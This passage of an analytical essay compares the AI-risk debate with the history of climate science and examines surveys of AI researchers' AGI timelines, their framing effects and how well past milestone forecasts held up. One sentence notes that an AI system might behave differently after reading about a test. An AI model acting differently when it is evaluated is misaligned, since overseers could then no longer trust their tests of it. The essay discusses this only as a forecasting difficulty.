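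Scientists still disagreed in the 1970s about how the climate would change. The veteran climatologist Helmut Landsberg thought the worst case was 2°C of warming over 400 years. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that people could trigger an ice age by quadrupling the amount of fine particles in the air, which reflect sunlight. Few papers from the time pointed to cooling, although many people now believe that most climatologists expected it. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) reviewed papers published from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 that pointed to warming, 20 that were neutral and 7 that pointed to cooling.

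Climatologists settled this dispute by testing. Hansen and his colleagues modelled the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali, which threw particles into the air, and correctly reproduced the size and timing of the brief cooling. By 1978 they could say that greenhouse warming had become the stronger effect. The following year, a panel under Jule Charney, a pioneer of climate modelling, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The ice cores and the ocean measurements came later. According to AIP, about 3% of published climate papers argued against the consensus around 2000, and none did by 2020.

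### Toy models or 1975?

Nielsen compares today's disagreement over superintelligence with the one between Arrhenius and Ångström, who reached opposite conclusions because they believed different "toy models". He thinks today's debate is still at that stage. People accept or reject the danger depending on how comfortable they are with heuristic arguments, and nobody has a detailed model that could settle it.

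Muehlhauser had suggested a later stage in his 2014 article for the World Economic Forum. He wrote that the study of AI risk had perhaps got as far as climate science had by 1975, when a few scientists had gathered the initial case for warming but there was no consensus. He also offered a more hopeful comparison with research in 1980 on chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase those chemicals out, and the problem proved easier to manage than pessimists had feared.

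The comparison with climate science in 1975 makes the study of AI risk in 2014 look more advanced than it was. In 2014 researchers worried about superintelligence had arguments but very few experiments. By 1975 climatologists had 17 years of Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide, and a group in Princeton had built a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere. Of the papers that Peterson and colleagues list up to the end of that year, about 20 pointed to warming and 5 to cooling. Climatologists still worked in separate groups on ice ages, particles and carbon dioxide, but each group had data.

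Nielsen is right about forecasts of risk, but AI researchers have got further with timing. For timing, they have something like Keeling's curve in their records of computing power and of the tasks that models can do. Nobody seriously disputes that these records show fast growth. For risk, researchers would need an equivalent of s, a measure of how much more dangerous a system becomes as it grows more capable. They don't have one, and they disagree about whether the number would be large, small or even positive.

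A field's stage also doesn't show which side of its dispute will turn out to be right. In 1971 a reader could find one calculation that pointed to dangerous warming and another that pointed to an ice age, and only the first held up. Nielsen mentions that people who dismiss the danger from superintelligence often think of the panics over the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug. If the debate over superintelligence is like the climate debate in 1900, either today's pessimists or today's optimists may be in the position of Arrhenius, who was later shown to be right about warming.

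AI researchers might at least reach agreement faster than climatologists did. The Planned Obsolescence essay says that the evidence on AI risk will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence on greenhouse gases, but that a consensus could form quickly because AI is changing so quickly. This argument has some merit, since climatologists had to wait decades for warming to stand out from natural variation, whereas AI researchers can test a new model within weeks of its release. But the eruption that tested Hansen's climate model remained a valid test for later ones, while an experiment on one AI model may tell researchers little about its successor.

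### Who are the climatologists of AI?

In late 2008 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to answer a short survey, and 3,146 did. Doran and Zimmerman asked whether human activity was a significant factor in changing average global temperatures. Scientists whose work was closer to climate research were more likely to say yes. In 2019 Doran and others repeated the survey with a slightly stricter question, whether the warming was mostly due to human activity.

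| Group | Yes in the 2009 paper | Number of people | Yes in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active climate specialists | 97% | 75 of 77 | 99% |
| Meteorologists | 64% | 23 of 36 | 91% |
| Economic geologists | 47% | 48 of 103 | 84% |
| All respondents | 82% | about 3,100 | 91% |

The 2009 specialists were climate scientists with more than half of their recent papers on climate change. The 2019 figure comes from *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021), which defined specialists differently and had 153 confirmed climate experts. Some of the other groups were small. The margin of error for the 36 meteorologists is about 16 percentage points either way.

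Press reports simplified the survey's results. Mongabay's *97 of climatologists say global warming is occurring and caused by humans* (2009) described the biggest doubters as petroleum geologists, as Doran also did, but the survey's category was economic geology, which also covers people who look for metal ores. Doran found the meteorologists more interesting. Weather Underground quoted him as saying that the public thinks meteorologists know climate, but most of them study very short-term phenomena.

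The people closest to a subject can be wrong. Belief in astrology is presumably highest among astrologers, since few people who doubt it take it up. There is good evidence that this kind of self-selection doesn't explain why climate specialists agree that humans are changing the climate. Their models made successful forecasts, and the other groups then moved towards their view. LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* singles out the economic geologists, whose agreement rose from 47% to 84% in ten years.

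Applying the survey to AI requires matching groups in AI to the groups surveyed, and the choice of match partly determines whom to believe. Machine-learning researchers are the climatologists if the subject is how neural networks work, but they look more like meteorologists if it is what extremely capable systems would do in the long run. They can often learn within days whether a change in training has improved a model, much as a forecaster learns whether it rained, but this tells them little about a far stronger system. On that long-run question, safety researchers would be the climatologists, and the staff of AI companies, who earn their living from the product, would be the economic geologists.

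Safety researchers are the best match for climatologists by subject. But even if the researchers who know the most about safety arguments also worry the most, they lack climatologists' track record, because they have not successfully forecast superintelligent behaviour. They are more like Hulburt and Callendar in the 1930s, who had studied carbon dioxide more closely than their critics. Hulburt and Callendar were right on the main point, but a layperson at the time had no good way to know that.

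AI companies are also only loosely comparable to economic geologists. Many people who work on AI for a living signed the 2023 statement about extinction, so having a financial interest in AI has not reliably made people doubt its dangers.

### Asking an oil company

Karnofsky compared AI researchers to energy companies, both solar and oil, asked to forecast the climate. He wrote that such companies have some of the relevant knowledge, but that forecasting is a different activity from building.

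Scientists at the oil company ExxonMobil forecast global warming well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, covers all 16 known projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal memos and published papers. Depending on the test, 63 to 83% of the projections accurately predicted the warming that followed. Their average was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in projections by university and government scientists, which were about as accurate. ExxonMobil's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

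In public, however, the company emphasised the uncertainties and disparaged climate models. Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against the industry, which is a reason to read their account of the company's motives with some care. Their accuracy figures are easier to trust because they come from the company's own documents and the same kind of tests that Hausfather's team used.

ExxonMobil's record supports Karnofsky's point that forecasting is separate work, although it seems to count against him that a company with a stake in the outcome made good forecasts. The forecasts came from scientists the company employed to model the climate, often alongside independent researchers, and not from its drilling engineers. The episode also suggests a different worry, that AI companies' researchers may understand the dangers well while the companies tell the public something else. Outsiders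 learned what ExxonMobil's scientists had told their managers only when journalists found the memos in 2015.

Karnofsky's comparison is also less fair on timing than on risk. An oil company may be a poor guide to what carbon dioxide does to the climate, but it knows more than most people about how much oil it can pump and what that will cost. Similarly, the date of AGI depends heavily on what AI companies build, and their researchers know about results and plans that outsiders have not seen. Hausfather and colleagues found that climate modellers were good at predicting how the planet would respond to carbon dioxide, but most of them overestimated how much would be in the air as a result of human activity. AI researchers, by contrast, probably know more about the work that leads to AGI than about its consequences.

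### Where the comparison fails

Climatologists have argued for a century about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, but they measure warming on the same scale. Hausfather's team could therefore check each projection against five separate records of global temperature. AI researchers have many tests but no common scale for how capable a system is, let alone how dangerous. They might even disagree about whether AGI has arrived, which would make it impossible to score forecasts of when it would arrive.

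Geologists could also use ice cores to test the theory of warming on climates that existed long before people did, but AI researchers have no record of an earlier superintelligence to test their forecasts against. Some people treat humanity's dominance over chimpanzees as a past case of one species outsmarting another, but it is only one case, and it differs from AI in that chimpanzees did not design us.

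People's choices affect both the climate and AI, but climatologists can separate those choices from the physics. Hansen published three scenarios in 1988 because he could not know how much people would emit. The value of s does not depend on how much they emit, so later scientists can use the real emissions to check his physics. AI researchers can write scenarios too. Bengio's four probabilities, for example, assume that regulation stays the same. But how a powerful AI system behaves depends on how its builders train it and what its users ask of it. If a warning leads the builders to train it differently, researchers have no tested formula for working out from the real choices whether the warning was right.

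Climate scientists also had time to develop their field. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that emissions had begun to rise only recently and that no climate science existed yet. He thinks waiting decades for a field to form would then be a very bad idea.

Nielsen adds what he calls a wildcard factor, which is that a superintelligence might do something decisive that people could not foresee, whereas detailed physical models can plausibly predict the climate. The unforeseen action would not necessarily be harmful. An AI system might also behave differently after reading about a test, while published research does not change how carbon dioxide behaves. Researchers who study today's AI models cannot assume that a superintelligent one would behave as those models do, but climatologists can assume that the air will obey the same physics in 2100.

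## What do AI researchers forecast, and how stable are their answers?

If AI researchers have authority on anything in this debate, it should be on when AGI will arrive, since that depends largely on their own work. Several teams have surveyed them about this since 2012. In the largest survey, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Other respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later.

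### Before ChatGPT

In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them, and asked by what year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied (31%). The median year for a 50% chance was 2040. Walsh points out that 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on AGI, and that people who work on AGI may be inclined to expect it early.

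Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues avoided that problem by writing to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports their 2016 survey, which 352 of 1,634 researchers (21%) answered. Their much stricter definition of HLMI required machines to beat people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. When they repeated the survey in 2022, after six more years of progress in AI, the date was 2060, only one year earlier.

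How strictly a survey defines its milestone can change the forecast by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey at three AI conferences in 2018 that asked what share of paid human tasks AI could take over. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. People at the conference on human-level AI again gave earlier dates than the rest.

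### The survey of October 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2025) reports the largest survey. The team emailed people who had published at any of six leading venues in 2022 and offered them $50 each. Their emails reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The team told invitees only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about the risks.

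One group of respondents forecast HLMI, which the team defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group forecast the full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups had to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

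| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Every task: 10% / 50% chance by | Every occupation: 10% / 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 / 2061 | 2036 / 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 / 2060 | 2050 / 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 / 2047 | 2037 / 2116 |

News reports often present 2047 as the typical researcher's date, but the team did not calculate it that way. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves:

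F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t),

where Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the event happens by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which F reaches 50%, and it may be nobody's own forecast. Suppose half the respondents were certain that HLMI would come before 2040 and the other half were certain that it would come after 2100. F would then stay at exactly 50% for sixty years.

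The survey also included something close to a forecast of superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty.

### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. A consistent forecaster must therefore accept that

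P(every occupation by year t) ≥ P(every task by year t).

The combined forecasts break this rule by a wide margin in all three surveys. In 2023 the HLMI group gave a 50% chance by 2047. The occupations group gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047. Each person answered only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But Grace's team assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average, and the difference must come from the questions.

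Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could explain a small gap. It could explain the whole gap only if the occupations group put the chance of a major disruption by 2047 at about 70%, since 0.3 × 50% is 15%.

The other difference is that the occupations group had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and had named an occupation that might be among the last. This probably made them think harder about difficult cases. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, their own field. We can't tell from the survey whether the HLMI group forgot the hard cases and gave dates that were too early, or the occupations group dwelt on them and gave dates that were too late.

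This matters for the claim to expertise because people who know when something will happen can usually recognise it when it is described differently. An astronomer gives the same date whether someone asks when the moon will cover the sun or when the sky will go dark at noon. If the researchers had worked out when machines would surpass people, the change from tasks to occupations should have made little difference to their forecasts. Many probably had not, since only 7.6% said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

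### Two ways to ask for a date

Grace's team also varied the question format. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

For a consistent person the format makes no difference. Suppose she thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it has not arrived already, and that there is an even chance of it within 20 years. Her probability for t years from now is

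P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20).

When asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years, she answers 29%, 50% and 75%. When asked how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, she answers 3, 20 and 66. All six answers lie on the same curve, so a researcher who saw either set would conclude that she expects a 50% chance within 20 years.

The actual respondents gave different answers depending on how the question was asked. Those given fixed probabilities and asked for years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Those given fixed periods and asked for probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Each group was half of the sample, and the published date of 2047 combines their answers. Fixed periods also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. One possible reason is that someone who has to name a year for 50% must start by supposing that HLMI will come, while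 someone who has to give a probability for the next ten years may think first of the obstacles.

Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The change of format moved the forecast for HLMI by 17 years. By comparison, the forecast moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

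Experience seems to have mattered less than either. Respondents with more citations or more years in the field did not give significantly different dates for HLMI, though the team compared groups of only about 35 to 65 people and could have missed a moderate difference. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Where someone studied as an undergraduate seems unlikely to affect their knowledge of the date so much.

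### What can be said for the surveys

A larger sample doesn't remove a framing effect, because the effect pushes most people in the same direction. Grace and colleagues give the usual defence that averaging removes much of the individual error, but with 20,000 respondents they would only have measured the gap between the two formats more precisely.

A better defence is that the surveys are useful for some purposes even if the 50% dates are unreliable. The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart. In 2023, both groups therefore gave at least a 10% chance of very capable machines within fifteen years, which is enough to justify some preparation. The surveys are also good for detecting changes of opinion. The 2022 and 2023 teams asked similar researchers the same questions, so any bias from the wording was probably much the same both times. The forecasts moved earlier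 in both versions.

In 2023, researchers expected HLMI sooner than they had in 2016, but they gave later dates than before for 15 of 18 narrower tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry.

The sample was reasonably broad, but it under-represented some of the people who might know most. Grace's team looked up a random selection of respondents and non-respondents. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and highly cited researchers were also less likely to reply. Staff at AI companies may have seen unpublished results.

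The team describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and they count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They still think that AI researchers are among the best people to make an educated guess, because of their familiarity with the technology. The framing effects do not refute this claim, because it only compares researchers with other people, whose guesses may be even less accurate.

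AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026), a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

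### Will current methods be enough?

Sceptics more often cite a survey that asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by AAAI (2025), the association whose Fellows had answered Etzioni's survey. Twenty-four senior researchers wrote the report and surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, as van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

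This is evidence that many researchers believed something important was missing, but it is much weaker evidence about when they expected AGI. A researcher who thinks scaling alone will fail could still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years, while another could think scaling will work but take until 2080. The first would be among the 76%, even though she expects AGI much sooner than the second.

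The question also covered all current AI approaches, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models. It is unclear which methods count as current approaches. Todd lists four sources of recent progress: training on more text, reinforcement learning (training by reward), giving a model more computing time to work on an answer, and software that lets it act as an agent. Someone who took "scaling" to mean only the first might answer "very unlikely", while someone with the same beliefs who included all four might not. AI companies also keep adding methods, so it will be hard to judge later whether the 76% were right.

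Of the same respondents, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to fix several of these problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts who began answering monthly surveys in June 2025 and will continue for at least three years. Tetlock and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton sceptic, are among the paper's co-authors.

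The institute recruited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. It added superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Fewer than one in ten of the experts on its recruitment lists took part, so the institute weighted the answers to match the makeup of the lists. The weighting did not change its main conclusions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 16 minutes for the survey by Grace's team. The institute pays people partly for accuracy, so most of its questions need a checkable outcome.

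In the first three surveys, the median expert expected AI to help with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median forecast also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put that chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

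The computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on average. The superforecasters expected slightly less progress, and the public expected considerably less. On a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath, for example, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Among Tetlock's political experts, too, some knowledge of the subject made a difference, but specialising in it made little. Economists and computer scientists could both be wrong, but their agreement suggests that either the relevant facts are available to anyone who follows the field, or knowing how to build AI does not help much in forecasting it.

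### The disputed 23%

The institute's most quoted result was about the overall speed of progress. Respondents read long descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress up to the end of 2030. The rapid scenario came closest to what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

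That was not what they had asked. The question was what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why a forecast of the panel's verdict can differ from a forecast of progress. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the chance that the panel will recognise it if it happens, and b the chance that the panel will announce it mistakenly if it doesn't. The chance that the panel announces rapid progress is

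p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, this comes to 36%. The real question was even more complicated, because it was about the share of panellists rather than the majority's choice. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread it, and others probably did too, so we don't know which question the 23% is an answer to.

The institute corrected its wording. It defended the design by arguing that someone can check in 2030 what the panel says, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was really rapid. It also said the mistake did not affect its main findings, which also rested on other questions. Both replies are fair, but titotal is right that it would have been easy to add a direct question about what the experts themselves believed.

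*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* makes the different objection that even the slow scenario assumes very capable AI by 2030. In that scenario, for instance, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no option to say so, and might have taken the scenario as a hint about what was reasonable. Defenders of the survey replied that most of the slow scenario was already close to what AI could do in 2025. That seems fair for the software, but less so for the robots.

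### AGI by 2050, with conditions

In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel directly about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, a system counts as AGI if it meets these requirements:

- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
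- Running it costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

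Anyone who quotes "AGI by 2050" without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

It reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which by interpolation is in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

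The result is also difficult to compare with the 2023 survey's forecast of 2047. The panel's AGI does not have to do physical work, so it need not replace a surgeon or a plumber, and it may cost more than the people it replaces. Those looser requirements should make it come sooner than HLMI, but it also has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. The institute's post also defines AGI inconsistently. A footnote describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. These differences in definition may affect the forecasts, since the earlier surveys got different answers when they asked about tasks and about occupations.

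Because the institute surveys a panel, it can ask the same people again. It repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes were small, given nine months of fast progress in AI.

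Later surveys did not produce a new date for AGI. The next one, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was about harm. Another, in June and July, asked how AI would affect health and wealth at different speeds of progress. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute reports that the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress up to 2030 was rapid, compared with about 2% in recent decades. That would be very strong growth, but most of these experts evidently did not expect even rapid progress to raise growth to wholly unfamiliar rates.

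### The heads of the laboratories

The people who run AI laboratories give much earlier dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). By "minimal AGI" Legg means an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

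These dates are about twenty years earlier than the survey medians. The median answers on the institute's panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), whereas Hassabis expects it by the end of 2029. Legg may differ from the panel partly because his standard for AGI is lower. Hassabis's standard is at least as high as the panel's, because he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which a system that knows only the physics of 1911 would have to discover general relativity.

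Laboratory leaders may know something the others don't, since they see new models first and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also have a reason to give early dates, because a company that seems close to AGI attracts investors and recruits. We can't separate these explanations by comparing dates. But the company staff on the institute's panel did not forecast noticeably faster progress than the economists. This suggests that working in the industry isn't enough to make people expect AGI soon, so any special knowledge would have to belong to a smaller group at the top.

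Hassabis's forecasts are not very stable either. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it was three to five years away. Between April and October, the latest year in his range moved from 2031 to 2029. New results during those six months may have justified the change, but his forecast could change again in the next six.

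## Have AI researchers' timing forecasts been better than other people's?

Forecasters who keep changing their dates may still turn out to be right, so the real test of AI researchers' insight is whether their forecasts came true. AGI had not arrived by December 2026, at least on the stricter definitions. But some forecasts can already be checked, because the dates in many old predictions of AGI have passed and researchers have also forecast narrower milestones along the way.

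Predictions whose dates have passed are a biased sample. A prediction of AGI by 1985 was proved wrong once 1985 had passed, but a prediction of AGI in 2200 can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives or 2200 passes. Until AGI arrives, the only predictions known to be wrong are those whose dates were too early.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the best-known check of past forecasts. Its database contained 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI comparable to a human mind. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. He and Sotala counted 62 as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert.

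Armstrong and Sotala could not tell experts' predictions from non-experts'. Experts' dates often differed from one another by fifty years. About a third of expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no one is an expert on when AI will arrive. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

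Four years later Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016), she explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about method. The column marked 62 predictions as resting on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's appeal to experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for his date therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

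Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. They suggest that AI researchers expected AI sooner than laypeople did, but not that the researchers were more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. If AGI arrives in the next few years, the AGI researchers will look most accurate, followed closely by the futurists. Most people who worked in AI will have done worse than the futurists, which would be odd if building AI systems gave people special insight into the date.

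### What happened to the milestones

Grace's surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are a better test, because her team also asked about dozens of narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with events up to June 2023. The table uses his dates and outcomes for that period and adds the 2023 forecasts and later outcomes. "Early" means that AI could do the task before the year by which researchers had given it even odds.

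| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | 2023 forecast | Reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2019 | On time for 2016; already done in 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2021 | Early for 2016; already done in 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2023 | On time for 2016; early for 2022 |
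| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | by 2033 | Not by June 2023 | Late for 2016 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021 | 2027 | by 2033 | Not by June 2023 | Late for 2016 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2025 | Early |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026, at least the proofs | Early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | November 2026, with human guidance | Early |

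The Putnam entry is based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in November 2025 reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the previous year's contest, where the best human score was 90. For the theorem milestone, Grace and colleagues also required AI to routinely come up with the theorems by itself, and it is less clear that any system does that.

The 2016 forecasts have been fairly accurate. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and six later, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about 9. He gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21, while always saying 50% would score 0.25. The formula given earlier for superforecasters counts both sides of each question, so it would double these scores. The researchers' score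 got worse when he multiplied or divided the time to every forecast date by 1.5.

A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose someone had known that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen but had no idea which. She could have given each of them 31% and scored

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21.

Nobody knew the total in advance, so getting the overall pace right was an achievement. The researchers also had some sense of the order, since their forecasts scored much worse (0.31) when Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones. But AI progressed faster than they expected at writing and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics.

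These verdicts involve some judgement. Levermore did not think in February 2023 that AI could yet earn high marks for a school essay, while Alexander counted that milestone as reached. Alexander's two tables are also inconsistent about whether AI could transcribe speech as well as people.

The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones had happened by June 2023, all earlier than the researchers predicted. Any milestone reached by then had to be early, because the earliest predicted date was 2024. But eight of the 32 milestones had already happened so early that the researchers had given this less than a 10% chance. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three would ever have happened that early.

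Three of the nine had already happened when Grace's team asked about them. The researchers thought AI would be good enough at poker to win the World Series in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten a past champion in 2019. They may have suspected a trick question, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for five more milestones. They thought these were four to ten years away, and ChatGPT met them when it came out about three months after the survey closed.

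Alexander suspects that many of them were not estimating dates. If "about six years" is what people say about any problem that seems hard but solvable, they will say it in 2016 and again in 2022. If the problem is then solved in 2023, the 2016 forecast will look much better than the 2022 one. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had always said the milestone was the same number of years away. The forecasts did not move steadily later, however. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had.

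### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala had used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an event whose timing is hard to predict. They distinguished "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from insight, which takes an idea nobody has had yet. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Armstrong and Sotala took the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that a proof was not close.

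In 2023 Grace's team asked when an AI, given a list of long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, would solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, with the company's AI, Claude.

Strictly, this proof doesn't meet the condition, because a mathematician steered the early stages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But the researchers' forecast was clearly far too pessimistic, even allowing for his help.

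A miss of 24 years doesn't by itself show that their probabilities were bad. If someone thinks a solution is equally likely in every year and gives even odds within 27 years, her chance for the first three years is

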